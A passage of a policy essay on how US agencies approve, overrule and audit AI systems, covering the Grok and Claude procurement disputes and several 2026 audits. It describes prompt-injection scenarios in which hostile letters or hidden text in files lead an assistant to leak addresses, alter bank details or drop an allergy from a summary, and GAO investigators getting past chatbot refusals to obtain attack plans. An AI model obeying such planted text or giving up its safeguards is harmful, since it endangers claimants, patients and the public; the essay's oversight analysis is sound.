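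Politics affected decisions about Claude more plainly than those about Grok. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi to support a presidential directive, and cited no test result. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge called the designation and related actions "illegal and baseless", but a second case was still before an appeals court in September. The Pentagon was removing Claude because of a dispute over contract terms, even though the NSA had reportedly found it less worrying than Grok.

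### Overruling the specialists

An official can overrule specialists in two ways. She can accept their finding and run the system anyway, since that decision is her job. She can also reject the finding, for example by saying that the letters don't really work, but she has no special competence to do this and should need contrary evidence, such as a second test.

Specialists can measure how often a hostile letter succeeds, but they are no more qualified than anyone else to judge how long claimants should wait for their money while the office repairs the assistant. Someone has to weigh the risk against the delay and take responsibility for the result. Specialists may also favour caution, because people will blame them for a leak but rarely for a delay.

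The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, has given the clearest argument from mission need. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that relying on a single model was a mistake, because the lead in AI changes every month, and that users found Grok much faster than its rivals. This is partly a security argument, because a department with one supplier is in trouble if that supplier fails. The department, which had itself ruled out Claude, also had ChatGPT and Gemini, so the argument supports having a second model more strongly than it supports Grok.

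Hegseth's AI strategy argues against delay. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", along with an instruction to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Delay does have drawbacks. One official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. If agencies refuse too many tools, staff may turn to ones that no assessor has examined. But the strategy's general rule can't settle a particular case, because it doesn't establish how large a security risk is or whether a two-week repair would remove it. Hegseth also includes secure use in his own definition of responsible AI, so even on his terms a serious security finding needs an answer.

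The main objection to overruling a recommendation is that officials often don't explain why. Branch (2026) complains in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* that agencies expanded their use of Grok without a pause, an independent evaluation or a public reassessment, as though OMB's rules were advisory. Branch works for Public Citizen, which has campaigned to remove Grok from government. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation goes further, arguing that the government is obliged to suspend Grok until it completes a full review.

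Branch's legal argument is weaker than the practical one. OMB's practices are binding only for high-impact uses, and not for national security systems. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* reports that staff at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had been piloting Grok since June 2025 while the Energy Department's testing and impact assessment were still in progress. This may not have broken OMB's rules, though it looks careless, because the staff were using Grok to answer questions and summarise documents, which may not count as high-impact, and OMB's deadline had not yet passed. Branch's practical argument is that new evidence should reopen an old approval, and the Pentagon's own guide supports this whenever the evidence changes the risk.

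The missing re-test is a separate problem. Stanley's account of the strikes on Iran suggests that Grok was useful, but only a re-test for the weaknesses originally found could show whether xAI had fixed them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to government testing in May 2026, so the government had a way to arrange a re-test.

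The official who accepts a risk also seldom bears it. If the benefits assistant leaks an address, the claimant is in danger and the official may have a difficult meeting. For a military model, the people at risk include soldiers who depend on its analysis and anyone living near a wrongly chosen target. This doesn't take away the official's right to decide, but it is a good reason to make her write the decision down. A defensible override would record:

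- the finding in the specialists' own words, with the version they tested and the attack success rate
- whether the official disputes the finding or accepts the risk, with contrary evidence if she disputes it
- the expected benefit, and why a restricted system or another model couldn't provide it
- who could be harmed, and what the agency will do to protect them
- the limits on the system in the meantime
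- the date of a re-test by someone who had no part in the decision, and the date on which the acceptance expires

The specialists and the inspector general should each get a copy. In the Grok case, the public knows some of the expected benefits but almost nothing else on the list. It isn't clear that anyone overruled a finding about the version now in use. The NSA did its review almost two years before Grok reached GenAI.mil, GSA judged Grok 4 for general federal use, and the Pentagon's assessors may have tested and approved a later version. The missing information may all be in a classified file. Secrecy is a fair reason to keep the NSA's findings from the public, but not from an inspector general or members of Congress with clearances.

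The benefits office could write such a record in an afternoon. Suppose a flood leaves 4,000 families waiting for emergency payments, and the official wants to run the assistant with file search on before the repair is ready, because she can't spare 25 hours of staff time a day. She cites the six letters, accepts the risk for 14 days and books the re-test. On the line about who could be harmed, she has to name claimants who are hiding from someone. The office already marks many of those files, so she can block the assistant from opening them and leave file search on for the rest.

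## Whether agencies carry out the checks

An authorising official signs on the strength of what her staff and suppliers tell her, so even a careful decision can rest on a safeguard that nobody switched on. Verification means that someone who isn't responsible for the system checks whether such claims are true. How much it proves depends on what the verifier looks at:

- **Documents.** Does a required record exist, such as an authorisation to operate or an impact assessment?
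- **Controls in place.** Does the safeguard that the record describes actually operate?
- **Resistance to attack.** Does the safeguard hold when a skilled person tries to defeat it?

Suppose the benefits office's security file states that the assistant can't change bank details. An auditor who reads the file can check the control itself by looking up the permissions of the assistant's account in the claims database. To test whether the control can be bypassed, a specialist would send letters that try to get round it, perhaps by making the assistant insert the attacker's account number into a change that a caseworker is about to approve.

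A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. Staff sometimes run a test without recording it, and a complete file may describe a filter that somebody turned off months ago. The recent US audits of agencies' AI have looked mainly at documents.

### Whether the documents exist

The inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* in May 2026, covering all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational. Staff had put 73 of them into operation without an authorisation to operate, and had not entered them in the department's database of security files. The other nine had an authorisation, but two of those lacked required documents in the database. Seven of the 82 uses, or about 9%, therefore had both an authorisation and the required documents.

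The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and asked for the reviews that should have determined whether they were. The chief information officer's office had either not done the reviews or not documented them.

USDA had met four of the seven OMB requirements that the inspectors checked. It had appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory. It had not updated its policies, written one for generative AI, or put in place the practices for high-impact uses. Those practices were the only requirement of the seven that would have made the department examine its systems, though they were not due until 3 April 2026, just after the inspectors finished their fieldwork. USDA OIG blamed a decision to put adoption ahead of cybersecurity.

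Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff told auditors that they had done some of the checks, but they could seldom prove it. In autumn 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on five high-impact models that help the IRS decide which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov, and the other three had been assessed under older OMB guidance that was no longer in force.

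Program managers and data scientists said they had checked the quality of the models' data, but FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that only one of the five models had records of such testing. The missing records are more worrying because all five models draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

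TIGTA was concerned about inaccurate and biased results, but the gap also matters for security. An agency can detect tampering with training data by comparing the data with the results of an earlier check, and the IRS can't do this if nobody kept those results.

GAO's April 2026 review of 13 AI purchases also dealt largely with documentation. GAO read the AI policies of four agencies (the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA) and found that none required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI. FEMA officials, for instance, noticed that their damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. Homeland Security has since retired the tool.

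Officials working on a claims tool at Veterans Affairs told GAO that the department's standard contract security terms were not good enough to protect veterans' information, so they were writing stronger ones. The stronger terms could help any agency buying a similar tool, but no policy required the officials to share them. GAO did not test the security of any of the 13 purchases. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed, including NIST's parent department, said they had trouble working out how to test AI.

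### Whether the controls are in place

The inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) went further and examined what staff typed into two general-purpose tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) covers 135 prompts that staff volunteered. TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools* reports that 79 were clinical: 56 were requests for draft clinical notes, 17 for summaries of a patient's care and six for something else. Because staff volunteered the prompts, the figures can't be used to estimate how much of all use is clinical, and VA had no means of measuring that.

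VA had not classed either tool as high-impact. Its AI leaders compared them to a search engine and left responsibility with the individual user. The inspectors called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while these tools write new text, including entries for medical records. VA had given the high-impact label to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Its pilot had a feedback loop and a way to spot patterns of error. The other two tools had neither, although clinicians used them for much the same work.

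The omission was partly deliberate. VA's AI leaders put fast access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical", according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. The inspectors noted that OMB's memorandum tells agencies both to cut needless bureaucracy and to manage risks, and that VA had given more weight to the first.

VA OIG was looking for danger to patients, not for attackers, but the missing controls would also matter in an attack. VA can't identify which records staff wrote with AI help. If a clinician pasted a file from an outside clinic into an AI tool, hidden text in the file could make the tool leave an allergy out of its summary. Even if a nurse caught the mistake, VA would have no ready way to find other notes that staff had drafted from files with the same hidden text.

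VA's own public account looks much better. For each deployed high-impact system, its inventory records whether staff completed the testing, independent review, monitoring and other required steps. A spokesman told Military Times that VA continuously monitors these systems and discontinues any use it can't bring into compliance (*VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, 2026). Even if that is true, it may not cover the two chat tools, because VA had never labelled them high-impact.

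The Netherlands Court of Audit examined controls more systematically in 2022, when it assessed nine algorithms that government bodies were using, from simple sets of rules to models that learn from data. It used a common framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethics and ordinary IT controls such as who has access. Only three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The weaknesses in the other six included poor control over the algorithm's performance and risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The office that oversees Dutch identity documents had outsourced an algorithm for judging passport photographs and could not itself check whether the results were correct.

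The Netherlands Court of Audit examined each algorithm separately using the same questions, so its results are easier to compare than the American ones. But its framework was mainly a list of controls, and a good result did not show that an algorithm would withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. In a broader but less detailed study in 2024, the court asked 70 government organisations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Like the American inventories, these figures rely on the organisations' own answers.

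The audit offices of the Netherlands, Finland, Germany, Norway and Britain have also written a joint guide to auditing machine learning. Besides reading files, the guide covers rerunning a model to see whether it reproduces its reported results. An auditor who did this at the IRS could have learned something about the four models that had no test records, if the agency had kept the code and data.

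### Whether the controls withstand attack

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok themselves. Without telling the developers, they opened accounts and tried to get help planning violent attacks. Kevin Walsh of GAO called this something of a departure from the office's usual reviews of government, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

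According to MeriTalk, the investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms a scenario meant to cause mass casualties and the other two an attack on the electricity grid. At some point, each platform refused a request, removed material or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, they judged the plans largely viable, though the answers included inaccurate maps and a date when the targeted event was not taking place.

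Four trials are too few to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed, but they show that one can. The companies mostly objected on other grounds. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over a web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said speed was outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

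OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and ran them on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. This result is encouraging but limited, because the investigators wrote those requests for the older model and would have tried something else if they had met more refusals.

Unlike the audits of agencies, the investigation tested resistance to attack, but only the safeguards against misuse by the person typing. It did not test whether a stranger's document can hijack an assistant, and it used the versions sold to the public, without any agency's files or permissions. For a benefits office that rents one of these models, the results show that a determined user can defeat the supplier's restrictions, but they are not direct evidence of whether a letter sent to the office could hijack its assistant.

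The method would carry over to government fairly easily. VA, for example, runs a public chatbot that it classes as high-impact. An auditor with an ordinary account could try to make it reveal its standing instructions or give false advice about a claim, without access to the model's weights. Testing an internal system with planted documents would take more cooperation from the agency, which would have to provide a copy of the system filled with invented records.

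### What the agencies promised

The American agencies accepted every recommendation in these audits.

| Audit | Highest level it reached | Agency's response |
|---|---|---|
| USDA OIG, May 2026 | Documents | Agreed to four recommendations, due 30 June, 30 September and (two of them) 31 December 2026 |
| TIGTA on the IRS, autumn 2026 | Documents | Agreed to two; says a data-quality process began on 13 July, with impact assessments due by November 2026 |
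| GAO on AI purchases, April 2026 | Documents | Four agencies agreed to record lessons; Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026 |
| VA OIG, June 2026 | Controls in place | Agreed, with completion due in April 2027 |

VA began to act before the inspector general's final report. In January, a short memo from the inspector general, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (VA OIG, 2026), had warned the department of a possible risk to patients. The department then put patient-safety staff on the committee that assesses AI and started work with the Defense Health Agency on tracking AI errors in a shared reporting system. This is a change, because the inspectors had found only one earlier meeting between the AI leaders and the safety centre. The response suggests that sending a short early memo can do more good than waiting for the full report.

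USDA's agreement with the recommendations may change less than it appears to, because the department can close them mostly by sending its finance office paperwork, including an assessment template, a regulation, a purchasing checklist and a description of the new authorisation process. Closure does not require an authorisation for any of the 73 uses, so the department could meet every deadline and still be running many of the same tools on the same terms.

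USDA also said in its reply that it would do a risk assessment where needed and "in the absence of any other risk assessment", and gave a FedRAMP authorisation as an example of an assessment that would count. This may avoid duplicate work, but FedRAMP covers the supplier's cloud service, not how a model behaves with USDA's own documents and permissions. USDA could therefore keep its commitment and still leave some of the riskiest behaviour unexamined.

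### What the numbers do not show

USDA OIG concluded that the department's AI could be vulnerable, but did not report that anyone had broken in or misled a model. The count of 73 uses without authorisation is good evidence that nobody with authority had accepted the risk of those tools, but weak evidence of how large the risk was. Some of the uses may be quite safe, and the department could bring the count to zero by having an official sign 73 forms in a week, without making any of the tools more secure.

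The totals behind these percentages are also unreliable. USDA compiles its inventory by asking the people who run AI tools to report them once a year, and the inspectors could not confirm that the list was complete. They used the 2024 list because the 2025 one did not appear until January 2026. If another 20 unauthorised tools were missing from that list, the share without an authorisation would rise only from 89% to 91%, but no security officer would know to look for those 20 tools.

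GAO found that the IRS's inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said were helping to build criminal tax cases, a use that an auditor would particularly want to see. The inventory is also growing fast. TIGTA counted 225 uses as of December 2025, while GAO's review, published in March 2026, was based on 129.

These audits can't be combined into a rate for the whole government. USDA's inspectors looked at every listed use, TIGTA at five models from one part of the IRS's work, and GAO at 13 purchases it had chosen for variety, and they asked different questions. Auditors also tend to look where they expect problems, so other agencies may be doing better. They may also be doing worse, because inspectors have little to count in a department whose staff never list their AI.

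The audits differ more on how often agencies carry out the checks than on why they don't. At USDA and VA, inspectors concluded that leaders had put rapid adoption ahead of safeguards. At the IRS, managers agreed that standard records would help but had not made them a priority. Three cases can't show that most agencies behave this way, but it is plausible, because the White House was pressing all of them to adopt AI quickly.

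### What limits the auditors

Few auditors know how to attack a model, and the agencies they audit are short of the same skills. One of the IRS divisions that use AI most has lost 63 people who worked on AI full- or part-time, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*. Another AI team had lost half its staff by May 2025, and the IRS paused or suspended that team's support for ten of its 11 projects. Such departures also make auditing harder, because if the person who checked a model's data has left and kept no notes, nobody can tell an inspector what the check involved.

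Audits are also slow compared with how quickly the products change. The USDA inspectors did their fieldwork remotely between July 2025 and March 2026. GAO's review of purchases took 18 months, and the newest contract it covered dated from February 2025. The delay matters less for a finding that a policy is missing than for a test of a rented model, which the supplier may have replaced before the auditor publishes.

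Auditors outside the supplier often can't explain what they observe. When GAO tested the chatbots, two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or a fault. The developer's logs would have shown which it was. An inspector general examining a rented model will have the same problem unless the agency's contract gives auditors access to the logs and permission to attack a copy of the system. An agency that wants its controls verified should ask for both before signing the contract.

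Agencies can also refuse to cooperate. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a GAO review of six agencies that had let in staff from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. The auditors could not establish how much access the team had to the agencies' systems or whether it followed the security rules, and two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. An auditor who wanted an AI system's access logs would need the same kind of records, although this dispute was about people and databases rather than models. GAO can sue an agency to get them, but the agency could easily have replaced that version of the model before the case ended.
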